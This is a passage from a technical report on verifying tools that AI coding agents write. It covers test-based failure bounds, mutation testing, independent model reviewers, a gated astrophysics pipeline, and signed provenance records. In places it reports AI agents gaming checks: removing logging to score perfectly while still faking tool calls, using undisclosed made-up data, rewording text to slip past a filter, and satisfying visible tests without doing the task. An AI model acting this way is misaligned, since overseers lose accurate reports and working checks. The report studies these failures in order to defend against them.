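If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. The earlier figure of almost 14 percent, for an author with no known faults in 20 tools, comes from the same formula. The table also shows how often a random sample would miss the comma fault, which affects 5 percent of the invented firm's invoices.

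| Cases, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing the comma fault |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 54% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

The firm's 9.2 percent limit applies to the probability that the tool is faulty, not to its failure rate. The last column connects the two. In the earlier example, a check that passed 20 percent of faulty tools left an 8.3 percent chance that an accepted tool was faulty. If the comma fault is typical, a check would need about 32 random invoices to achieve this. With only 12, the chance that an accepted tool is faulty would be almost 20 percent, more than twice the limit.

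A small test suite can show that a tool is unreliable more easily than it can show that a tool is reliable. The median tool in EvolveTool-Bench was tested on 11 inputs. If those inputs had been drawn at random from real use, failing all 11 would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a tool is right less than a quarter of the time, but a tool that passed all 11 could still fail on almost a quarter of its inputs.

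Random sampling also takes many cases to exclude rare faults. The invented firm expects a net saving of $920, would notice a fault after 1,000 calls, and loses $200 for each wrong total. A failure rate above 0.46 percent would therefore cost more than the tool saves. To rule that out by sampling alone, the firm would need to test about 650 invoices without a wrong total, which is more than a month's supply. Testing one invoice with a decimal comma is enough to reveal the comma fault. It makes sense to choose cases deliberately for the faults somebody can name and to draw random cases for the rest, but only the random cases count towards *n*.

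The bound fails when the cases don't resemble real use. Suppose a fifth of the firm's invoices come from foreign suppliers, but all 300 test invoices come from domestic ones. The 1 percent bound then applies only to domestic invoices. The tool could fail on every foreign invoice, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8 percent. The bound also requires the cases to be independent. If the 300 invoices come from three suppliers who each use one template, they are closer to three cases than to 300.

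A case also stops being held out once the author has used it to repair the tool. If one invoice in 300 fails, the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To bring it back down, the firm has to test the repaired tool on fresh invoices rather than rerun the same 300. Jarmak sets similar conditions for trusting a benchmark score: the tasks must match the intended work, the solution must not depend on earlier exposure to the answers, and the tests must reject wrong code.

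### Testing the tests

A team can use mutation testing to check whether a test suite rejects wrong code. A program makes small changes to copies of the tool and runs the suite on each altered copy, or mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants caught. One mutant of the invoice reader might return the net amount instead of the total, another might drop the cents, and a third might treat every comma as a thousands separator. A suite that only checks for a positive number would miss all three. Each missed mutant points to a missing test, unless the change made no difference to what the tool does. No test can catch a mutant that behaves the same as the original, so the best achievable score may be below 100 percent.

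Shallow tests can score very badly on this measure. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives an example in which a model repairs eleven lines of code and an adversary then writes eight subtly wrong versions of the repair. A test that only checks that the reported input no longer causes an error catches at most one of the eight.

Egashira and colleagues measured the same weakness on a large scale. They gave agents detailed specifications for 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke a single requirement. The best suites, from Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5 percent of the mutants, and those from GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1 percent. Of the individual tests, 96.1 and 94.3 percent respectively were valid, so someone who checked a few would have found little wrong.

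The agents' tests mostly left out combinations and unusual cases. One specification stated that a search command accepts several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite tested the command with only one file, so the mutant survived. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell but passed Opus 5's test, which checked only that the script was long and mentioned the commands. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run a correct version of each application raised its score only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. The combined suites of three models still missed 41 percent of the mutants.

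These mutants were unusually hard to catch because Egashira and colleagues selected and refined them so that, in 73 percent of cases, exactly one test in the reference suite failed. In Sion and April's study, the builder's own tests caught about 95 percent of ordinary mutants of three small services, and most generated tools are closer in size to those services. The quality of the contract probably matters more. On 30 of the applications, replacing the detailed specification with the developers' ordinary documentation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25.5 to 4.0 percent. If the invoice reader's contract doesn't mention decimal commas, an agent has little reason to test them.

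### Who should write and hold the tests

Like the mistaken assumption about commas, an omission can enter both the code and its tests. Shafique and colleagues found this even in a workflow that had several safeguards against it. One stage turned the manual into a checklist and a test suite before any code was written. Another stage wrote the program, and agents with a fresh context then audited it.

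One of the utilities was make, which builds software from instructions in a file. It passed all the agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug. Eleven command-line options in less, a program for viewing text, had no effect, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests had checked only that the program accepted an option. Real work was a much stronger test than a suite derived from the same document as the code. The equivalent test for the invoice reader is a month of real invoices whose totals clerks have already checked.

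Sion and April compared the builder's tests with those of a separate agent that used the same model but had not seen the builder's conversation. This verifier wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. Its tests caught 95.4 percent of 46 planted faults, averaged over five runs, while the builder's caught 85.1 percent. All of the builder's programs were correct, so the faults its tests missed were not due to a misunderstanding. It had implemented some subtle behaviour without testing it, so a later change could have broken that behaviour unnoticed.

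The gain was modest and uneven. On one of the three services the verifier did no better than the builder, and the two differed on only 12 of the 46 faults. A verifier built on another company's model, GPT-5.5, caught 85.1 percent, no more than the builder's own tests, though one pair of models is too few to tell whether the company or the model's ability made the difference. Starting fresh seems to have helped more than using a different model. Working from the specification also revealed ambiguities, with at least one open question in 91 percent of the runs.

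The author's tests are useful for developing a tool but shouldn't count towards its admission. Someone who knows the work should choose the held-out cases and supply the right answers, and a separate agent can write more tests from the contract before it sees the code. The team should store these tests where the author cannot read them, partly because agents sometimes satisfy the tests they can see without doing the task. When a tool fails, Sion and April would tell its author which guarantee the tool broke, on what input and with what result, but would not reveal the test itself. Each report uses up a held-out case, so the team needs a reserve.

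### Tests that reject sound tools

Stricter testing also produces more false rejections. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 software repairs. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors chose the problems most likely to have flawed tests, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But even if all the remaining problems were sound, about 16 percent of the 500 would have flawed tests.

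A few wrong tests are enough to block a good tool. If each test independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a suite of 50 tests will reject a perfect tool 64 percent of the time. In Sion and April's study, only 0.7 percent of the best verifier's tests were wrong, but they blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open. A failed test may therefore mean that someone needs to decide what the contract requires, and that should be someone who knows the work rather than the tool's author.

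The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Sion and April's program at first called every test without its arguments, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. They learned of the problem after a builder rejected a batch of failure reports and explained why. A reference solution, such as the ones Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used, exposes many such errors before they matter. Another method is to plant defects in the scoring code. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight checks for such code and an experiment that planted seven kinds of defect in three scoring setups. The checks detected every kind in all three setups, although on a stricter count they caught 56 of 63 cases.

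### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers, which no number of tests can do. For the invoice reader, a proof could establish that the conversion routine returns the right number for every amount in either format, whereas tests could only put an upper bound on its failure rate. Sion and April suggest that formal verification can replace testing where a guarantee is critical and the code is suitable.

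The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. A separate argument has to show that the specification, together with assumptions about the world, gives users what they need. The conversion routine could be provably correct while the PDF software passes it the wrong text. And if the specification treats every comma as a thousands separator, the faulty invoice reader can be proved correct.

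## Automatic checks followed by an independent review

Neither tests nor a proof can correct a faulty specification, so someone other than the author should also read the tool after automatic checks have rejected what they can. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, measured how many faults each step stops. In Zhou's system, auto_research, agents analyse X-ray telescope observations and write the analysis tools they lack.

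### From brief to commit

When a tool is missing, an agent called the lead writes a brief for the coding agent. One brief included the function's name and inputs, the formula for each step, and what the tool should return. Nobody knows the right answer to a new research question in advance, so the lead asks mainly for property tests and comparisons with trusted routines. The coding agent can question its brief. In one session, it noticed that it was supposed to avoid two large software packages but also reuse a routine that loads them, and the lead agreed that the coding agent should write its own routine.

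The finished code then goes through seven automatic checks, which together form the gate. The last column of the table shows how each check applies to the invented invoice reader.

| Check | What it requires | Invented invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Each test has the same outcome twice, and one test runs the tool twice on real data | The same PDF gives the same total both times |
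| Tests | The changed test files pass, with at least one passing test | The invoice for 1,240.50 returns 1240.50 |
| Wording | Comments and text contain none of 35 phrases that often accompany invented results | Rejects a comment that mentions "dummy data" |
| Invented data | No empty stand-in functions or added binary data; random numbers and fixed lists go to the reviewer as findings | Rejects a due-date function with nothing in it |
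| Valid code | Python can parse every changed file | Rejects a missing bracket |
| Structure | The tool has a description and a test file, and changes stay in permitted folders | Rejects a tool without tests |
| Provenance | Numbers returned in the tests appear in the recorded output | The returned total matches the recorded one |

An invoice reader with the comma fault would pass all seven checks if its tests contained only English-style numbers. The reviewer, a model from a different provider than the coder's, is meant to catch faults like this. It receives the brief, the changes and the gate's report, and can read the rest of the toolkit. It judges whether the code follows the brief and whether the tests are adequate. It keeps no memory of earlier submissions, because other researchers have found that reviewing agents are more likely to approve vulnerable code when told it was approved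 before.

After a rejection, the coder usually repairs the code and resubmits it, up to a default limit of five submissions. The lead can reply to a rejection it considers unfounded, and the reviewer then reconsiders the same code. A tool that passes both the gate and the review becomes a single commit on a working branch, and a person decides later whether to promote it. If a tool never passes both, the attempt ends in a declared failure, and the pipeline restores the branch to its earlier state.

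The prompts tell the agents that they will not be penalized for reporting failure. Zhou bases this on an experiment in which seven models received tasks with missing or insufficient data. When the instructions forbade them to report failure, the models used made-up data without disclosing it in 20.6 percent of runs. When they could report failure, the rate was 3.2 percent.

### Why the cheap checks come first

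The gate's checks are ordinary programs that use almost no compute, while each review requires a call to a capable model. Each rejection by the gate avoids one of those calls. Over 252 coding sessions, the gate rejected 68 of 386 submissions. Banned phrases contributed to 52 rejections, failing tests to 10 and missing structure to 6.

The check for banned phrases also caused the most false rejections. Zhou accepts them because the coder only has to reword the text and resubmit it. But rewording can also hide a real problem. In one session, the gate rejected a test file for the word "synthetic". The lead had earlier ruled that a test must never generate data. The coder changed the wording, and the reviewer approved the tests even though they still wrote two tables of made-up data. The tables did no harm, since it is normal to test a tool on made-up input with a known answer. But the same rewording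 would have got fraudulent data past the gate.

Scripts are also more reliable than models for any check that arithmetic can settle. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a model that had to convert units before reporting that two numbers in a scientific result disagreed. On five pieces of work without faults, it used the right constant and inputs but got the multiplication wrong, by up to about 20 times the discrepancy it was judging. A four-line script made the same comparison correctly every time.

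The agents can't edit the gate because its code sits in a separate repository that the operating system keeps them out of. Zhou cites an experiment that shows why this matters. A self-modifying coding agent was scored on how rarely its model faked tool calls, using markers in a log. The agent removed the logging and got a perfect score while its model kept faking calls. Locking the gate doesn't protect the tests, however, since the coder writes them and the gate only runs them. The reviewer has to judge whether they test anything.

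### Sixty-five planted defects

Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and prepared 69 changes without a planted defect as controls. GPT-5.6 Sol was the reviewer.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by gate | Stopped by review | Reached a commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | – | 0 |
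| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects that exploit known gaps in the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All planted defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Controls | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The gate stopped 28 percent of the defects and none of the wrong results that the tests missed. The review stopped 46 of the 47 defects that got past the gate. It seems to have rejected them for the right reasons, since another model read the stated objections and found that 44 of the 46 named the planted defect. In a small trial by Dong and Chen, scripts with a role similar to the gate's caught 17 of 43 planted defects and blocked none of ten clean pieces of work.

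With the review disabled, 46 of the 65 defects reached a commit (one fewer than passed the gate in the main run). Disabling either the gate's scan for suspicious code or its run of the tool's own tests let no additional defects through, because the reviewer caught everything the missing check would have stopped. The gate therefore seems to save money more than it improves detection, at least with this reviewer. Zhou disabled only one check at a time, so the benchmark doesn't show how the reviewer would perform without the gate.

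### The cost of a strict reviewer

The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Calling these "false rejections" is slightly unfair, because most of the objections pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Such an objection exposed a fault in a plotting tool from one of Zhou's analyses. The tool treated a missing catalogue file as an empty catalogue and reported success. The reviewer rejected it twice before approving a third version. An invoice reader that returned a total of zero for a missing file would have the same fault.

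A rejection from this reviewer is still weak evidence that a tool is faulty. If 30 percent of submitted tools are faulty, as in the earlier example, about 24 percent of those that pass the gate will be faulty. That share rises only to 34 percent among the tools the reviewer rejects, but falls to 1.5 percent among those it approves. The team can therefore learn a good deal from an approval, but it has to read the reviewer's objection to judge whether a rejected tool is faulty.

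Zhou compared eight models from five providers as reviewers. Each detected between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models detected the most defects and also rejected the most controls. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently outperformed the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 at code review.

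The verdicts were also unstable. Zhou gave each model the same defect-free package ten times, and the GPT models sometimes approved it and sometimes rejected it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also inconsistent about the one planted defect that reached a commit. It approved the package in the main run but rejected the identical package in both runs with a gate check disabled.

To measure costs, Zhou had the pipeline try to write the same tool 25 times, each time with one of four models as the coder. It committed a tool in 21 attempts, and the other four ended with a reviewer's objection unresolved. The median cost per attempt ranged from $6.50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to $82 with Claude Sonnet 5, and the median time ranged from 43 to 116 minutes. With Sonnet 5, the coder accounted for a median of 89 percent of the cost, so a rejection is expensive mainly because the coder has to work on the tool again.

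A strict reviewer can also leave a team without a tool it needs. In a separate analysis, the reviewer rejected all five submissions of one tool for reasons such as reusing outdated output files. Using tools already in the toolkit, the agents then recovered only 8 of the 14 quantities they had set out to measure, and they reported the result as partial. A missing measurement is probably better than a wrong one here, though that may not be true for a firm that has to pay its suppliers by Friday.

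### How many accepted tools are faulty?

The calculation for accepted tools has the same form as the one for the agent's own success report. If 30 percent of submissions are faulty, the share of faulty tools among those that pass both steps is

0.30 × 1/65 / (0.30 × 1/65 + 0.70 × 29/69) ≈ 1.5%.

This figure rests on only one miss in 65, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate extends up to about 8.3 percent. The table includes this pessimistic value.

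| What the tool has passed | Faulty tools accepted | Sound tools accepted | Share of accepted tools that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 72% | 100% | 24% |
| Gate and review, one submission | 1.5% | 42% | 1.5% |
| The same, at the upper limit | 8.3% | 42% | 7.8% |
| Gate and review, up to five independent submissions | 7.5% | 93% | 3.3% |
| The same, at the upper limit | 35% | 93% | 13.9% |

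The invented firm may admit its invoice reader if the probability of a defect is below 9.2 percent. The probability is far above this threshold after the gate alone, but below it after the gate and a single review, even at the upper limit of the estimate. For the version that also sends payments, the threshold is 0.92 percent, and the best estimate after the gate and review is still too high at 1.5 percent.

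The false rejections raise the upper-limit figure because turning away sound tools leaves a larger share of faulty ones among those accepted. If the reviewer missed 8.3 percent of faulty tools but approved every sound one, only 3.4 percent of the accepted tools would be faulty. A more lenient reviewer would not solve the problem if it also missed more defects. One that accepted every sound tool but detected only 31 of the 47 defects would leave 9.5 percent of accepted tools faulty, just over the firm's limit.

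Repeated submissions could also take the share over the limit. The last two rows assume that a faulty tool stays faulty and gets an independent verdict each time. Even with three submissions, the share at the upper limit would be 10.8 percent. The assumption that faults persist is too pessimistic in one respect, because the coder normally repairs what the reviewer complained about. But the coder may repair the wrong thing, and a reviewer that gives different verdicts on identical code will sometimes approve a bad tool if it is resubmitted often enough. The team should therefore record how many attempts a tool needed. A tool that passes on its fifth attempt should be tested on another set of held-out cases before anyone relies on it.

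### Why planted defects may mislead

All of these figures are valid only if the checks would catch real faults as often as they caught planted ones. That is doubtful, and most of the reasons for doubt suggest that the benchmark overstates how well the reviewer would detect real faults.

Eleven of the 65 defects came from objections that reviewers, also GPT models, had raised during Zhou's earlier analyses, so a model had already shown it could notice them. Without those eleven, the result is one miss in 54, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 9.9 percent. About 9.2 percent of accepted tools would then be faulty after a single submission, which leaves no margin for the invoice reader. Zhou also chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected the most defects in this benchmark, and the best of eight reviewers on one set of defects will often do worse on the next.

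The gate's 28 percent also depends on how many defects of each kind Zhou decided to plant. If most real faults are like the comma fault, giving a wrong result that the author's tests miss, the gate will stop almost none of them. The checks concentrate on changed code, but a new tool may depend on old code. For example, a routine written by a person in auto_research dropped the data from one of the telescope's three detectors and stayed in the trusted code until somebody reported it.

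Detection was far lower in Song's (2026) *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The best pairing of two reviews found 56.7 percent of the errors. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Song required reviewers to find each error, whereas Zhou's reviewer only had to reject a package with one planted defect. Still, a team shouldn't expect its own reviewer to match Zhou's 46 out of 47. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found that reviewers performed much worse on real proposed software changes than on artificial examples. The best precaution is to record the faults that turn up after admission and add them to the planted ones.

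### Does the reviewer have to come from another provider?

A second check helps only by catching faults that the first one missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an author's own checks miss 20 percent of faults and a reviewer misses 10 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 2 percent of faults get past both. If the author also missed every fault that the reviewer misses, 10 percent do. When the same model, or two similar ones, writes and reviews the code, the errors may be correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than chance would predict.

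Dong and Chen designed their CrossAudit protocol to address this worry. The reviewer must come from a different vendor than the author agent, and it sees the finished files but not the author's prompts or reasoning. Scripts run first, and no model can overrule a failed script. The reviewer may block work only by citing a written rule that a competent reader could apply without further judgement, so complaints about style or taste become advisory notes. Unlike the lead in auto_research, the author agent may not argue with a finding. After three rounds without agreement, a person decides. The protocol records reports and disputes as commits, ties each verdict to the exact version it covers, and lets nothing proceed without a valid verdict.

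Dong and Chen acknowledge that little evidence supports choosing a reviewer from a different vendor. They describe shared blind spots as a conjecture, and their own trial doesn't test it, because a script generated the work and neither reviewer was judging output from a related model. They had also meant to keep the list of 43 planted defects secret but published it by mistake, as an audit by another vendor's model pointed out. A Claude-based reviewer found 38 of the defects. GPT-5.1 found 41 by the lenient count and 37 by the strict one, but it blocked all 30 pieces of work, including the ten clean ones, as a program that always answered "block" would have done. Much of the disagreement between the reviewers came from a rule that every numeric entry must have a unit and a source, which GPT-5.1 applied literally and the Claude-based reviewer applied according to its apparent intent.

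CrossAudit has also run in a chemistry project, where an OpenAI agent audited a Claude-based agent. Over 21 audits, the auditor raised 23 distinct findings, and later audits confirmed that the project had fixed 20 of them. The project did not compare this auditor with one from the same vendor as the audited agent.

#### Do models favour their own output?

Both Zhou and Dong and Chen cite research in which models rated their own answers more highly than other models' answers. Later studies differ on how large this bias is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to 200 medical questions and found that they clearly preferred their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the preference by about 8 percent. If that result carries over to code, hiding the author's identity from the reviewer would do little to reduce the bias, because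 the reviewer would be responding to style or habits of reasoning.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, found no significant self-preference after it accounted for the quality of the output. A good model may rate its own work highly because the work is good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which measures whether a model prefers its own wrong answers more often than it prefers equally wrong answers from a comparable model. The bias may also extend to other models from the same family, as in several studies cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Even a model that is biased when ranking answers could still be good at finding faults in a program, which is a different task.

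#### Do different providers' models make different mistakes?

Different models make different mistakes to some extent, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same provider had more correlated errors, which supports choosing a reviewing model from a different provider. But more accurate models also had highly correlated errors across providers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 568 questions. None of these results concerns code review, but they are a reason to doubt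 that two leading models will overlook different things.

#### Direct comparisons

In five of Zhou's 25 attempts to write the same tool, the coder and the reviewer both came from OpenAI.

| Coder, with GPT-5.6 Sol as reviewer | Attempts | Tools committed | Rejections by the reviewer per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 7 | 2.2 |
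| GPT-5.6 Terra (same provider) | 5 | 5 | 2.8 |

The reviewer doesn't seem to have favored GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, since it rejected Terra's work at least as often as any other model's. But five attempts are very few, and Zhou did not count the defects left in the committed tools, so the comparison can't show whether the reviewer missed more of Terra's mistakes. The planted defects can't show this either, because Zhou did not vary which model wrote the faulty code.

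Song made a more direct test, using 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers were Opus itself in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. GPT-5.4's score, which combined the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were real, did not differ significantly from Opus's. But the two models found partly different errors. One review from each together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, against 42.7 percent for two reviews by Opus. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, however, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper Gemini model did no better than Opus. Song also lacks the raw output of the Opus reviews, which makes those results harder to check.

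The benefit of review can depend on which model writes the code and which one reviews it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
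|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, 13 correct programs ended up wrong and only 3 wrong ones ended up correct. The reviewer's ability relative to the author's explains the results better than the difference in provider, which should have improved both mixed pairs if it helped in itself. The experiment also suggests that a reviewer should describe faults and leave the repairs to the author, as in auto_research. If a reviewer changes the code, the new version has to go through the gate and the tests again.

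In Sion and April's experiment, too, a test-writing agent built on another company's model caught no more planted faults than the builder's own tests. The advantage of using a different provider is therefore still an assumption. It is easy to act on, and it is a reasonable way to choose between two reviewers that perform equally well. A team that wants to know which reviewer to use would learn more by trying several models on its own tools, some with planted defects and some left clean as controls. Zhou's whole benchmark cost $259 in model fees.

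### Checks that fail in other ways

Since two language models may make the same mistake, a team also needs checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Li sorts the checks in published skill libraries by cost and by the range of defects they can catch.

| Kind of check | When it happens | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests or trial tasks | Before admission | High | Narrow: only the cases that ran |
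| A model judging against written criteria | Before admission and in periodic reviews | Medium | Medium |
| Several model judges voting | Before admission and in periodic reviews | Medium | Wide |
| Formal rules about the library's structure | Before admission and in periodic reviews | Medium | Wide |
| Undoing a change if recent tasks get worse | Before admission and in periodic reviews | Medium | Behaviour on those tasks |
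| Keeping tools that prove useful | During use | Low | Known only later |
| Security review and simulated attacks | Before admission and during use | Medium | Hostile code and inputs |

The ratings are Li's qualitative judgements, and they don't all fit auto_research. Li rates running code as expensive because in many systems it means sending an agent through whole tasks on a website or in a simulator. Running a small function's tests takes very few resources, so they belong in the gate. Li's rating of voting as having wide coverage is based on a single system with three model judges, and if the judges share their errors, the second and third votes add little. Judging a tool by its usefulness takes few resources, but a harmful tool can do damage before enough evidence accumulates.

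Li finds good evidence that some check is better than none. In one system, removing the model that checked new skills cut the pass rate on SkillsBench from 71.1 to 41.1 percent. In another, agents without the practice and checking stages did worse on the hardest web tasks than agents with no skill library. But Li warns against concluding that more checking is always better. For the invoice reader, a review by another model would probably add less than a comparison with last month's totals, which clerks took directly from the invoices.

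## Recording where a tool came from and what was checked

Tests and reviews are evidence about one version of a tool. Suppose the invented firm's reviewer approves the invoice reader on Tuesday, and on Thursday an agent working on another task edits the file. The firm may still have a good tool, but nobody has tested it. If there is one chance in 20 that the file in the library is not the one that passed, and 30 percent of unchecked files are faulty, the 8.3 percent chance of a defect from the earlier example becomes

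0.95 × 8.3% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 9.4%.

A provenance record lists who or what made a tool, what it was made from, and which checks it passed. A firm can use the record to notice an edit to the tool before it runs again. People investigating a fault months later can also use it to see what the agent had been asked to do and what nobody had tested.

### A record for the invoice reader

A short record for the invoice reader might look like this. All the entries are invented.

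| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| File | Invoice reader, version 3, hash 9f2c…e41b | Library software computes it |
| Request | Accounts department, 2 November 2026: read supplier invoices for the payment run | The person who asked |
| Author | Model M, version 4.2, in harness H, version 1.9 | Harness log and the model provider's replies |
| Brief and contract | Hashes of both documents | Library software computes them |
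| Dependencies | Python 3.14, PDF library 5.2 | Test program lists the installed software |
| Tests | Passed the gate on the second submission; no wrong total on 60 held-out invoices | Test program's log |
| Not tested | Suppliers outside Europe | The person who chose the test cases |
| Review | Approved by model R, version 2, on the second submission; hash of its report | Review log |
| Approval | Head of accounts, 5 November 2026, for trial use only | That person's signature |
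| Replaces | Version 2, hash 41d0…77ac | Library history |

The hash identifies the exact file, which a name and version number can't do, since an agent can edit a file without changing either. A later investigator can use the request to find out whom to ask when the contract is ambiguous. The author field includes the harness because the same model can perform quite differently in a different harness. If a model later turns out to make a systematic mistake, the firm can use this field to list every tool that the model wrote.

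The brief helps the firm tell whether a mistake came from the code or from the instructions. If the brief said that commas separate thousands, the agent did what it was asked, and rewriting the code from the same brief would reproduce the fault. The firm also needs the list of dependencies because a new version of the PDF library could change the text that the invoice reader receives without changing the invoice reader's hash.

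The record gives the number of submissions because a pass after several attempts is weaker evidence. People tend to leave out what they didn't test. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires an AI assistant that fixes a bug to state explicitly if it could not build or test the fix, or could not reproduce the bug, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. The approval field gives the scope of the decision, so that nobody treats approval for trial use as permission to schedule payments. The last field identifies the version to return to if this one fails.

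The logs of auto_research, the astronomy pipeline described earlier, contain much of this information. For one tool, Zhou reproduces the gate's rejection with the file and line that caused it, the later pass with a hash of the gate's report, the reviewer's approval and reasons, and the hash of the resulting commit.

### Binding the record to the code

A record is of little use if someone can attach it to a different file, or change it afterwards without anyone noticing. The usual method of preventing this has five steps:

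1. The library software computes the hash of every file in the tool's package.
2. The test program writes a statement about those hashes, for example that the files passed certain tests on 4 November.
3. The test program signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, and changing even one character of the statement makes the signature invalid. The signed statement is an attestation.
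4. The reviewer and the person who approves the tool sign their own statements about the same hashes.
5. Before the tool runs, the loading program computes the hashes again, looks for the required attestations, and checks that each signature is valid and comes from someone entitled to make that statement. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it refuses to run the tool.

A team can easily leave out the last step, verifying the attestation before use, because everything appears to work without it. But this check stops the file edited on Thursday from being used. Without it, the attestation only helps to explain the damage later.

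A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the statement. If the coding agent can use the test program's key, it can sign its own test results. The firm therefore has to keep the keys where the agent cannot reach them, for the same reason that auto_research keeps the gate's code in a separate repository.

Teams can use existing file formats and methods for handling keys. The open framework in-toto gives attestation statements a common layout, with the files and their hashes first, then the type of claim, then the claim itself. A project can also use in-toto to define the steps its software must go through and who may carry out each one. The verifying program then checks that the files leaving one step have the same hashes as the files entering the next. For the invoice reader, this would expose a change made between the tests and the review.

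Sigstore is a set of free services that lets people sign software without looking after long-lived private keys. A person or an automated job logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and expires within minutes. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log, where account owners can look for signatures that somebody else made in their name. A firm that doesn't want to publish who signed what can run a private copy of the services.

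SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for describing how well a project protects this kind of evidence. SLSA (2025) introduced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. It has a Build Track for how a finished package was made, and it added a Source Track for how people write, review and manage the code. The table gives SLSA's list of build levels and Barnes's (2026) summary of the source levels, from *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*.

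| Level | Build Track | Source Track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the package was built | The code is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | A change log gives the history and provenance of the code |
| 3 | The build service also resists tampering during the build | Technical controls enforce the project's rules continuously |
| 4 | – | Several trusted people review the code independently |

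SLSA's *Tracks* explains that at the lowest build level, provenance only has to exist. An agent could write it. From level 2 upwards, the provenance comes from a service that the code's author doesn't control, which makes it much stronger evidence of what happened.

The Source Track is the more useful of the two for most generated tools, since a Python script usually needs little or no building before it runs. The fourth source level refers to "trusted people". If that means only humans, a team that uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer can't count its approval towards that level. Neither track sets a standard for the tests, so an invoice reader could reach the top of both and still have the comma fault.

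People who rely on a signed test result still have to trust whoever ran the test. The firm can make the test repeatable by keeping the tool, its dependencies, the held-out invoices, the correct totals and the test program, each identified by its hash. Somebody else can then run the test again and sign a second attestation. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for AI-assisted research. Its top level includes attestations from several independent researchers that they have regenerated the analysis.

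### Labels that authors write themselves

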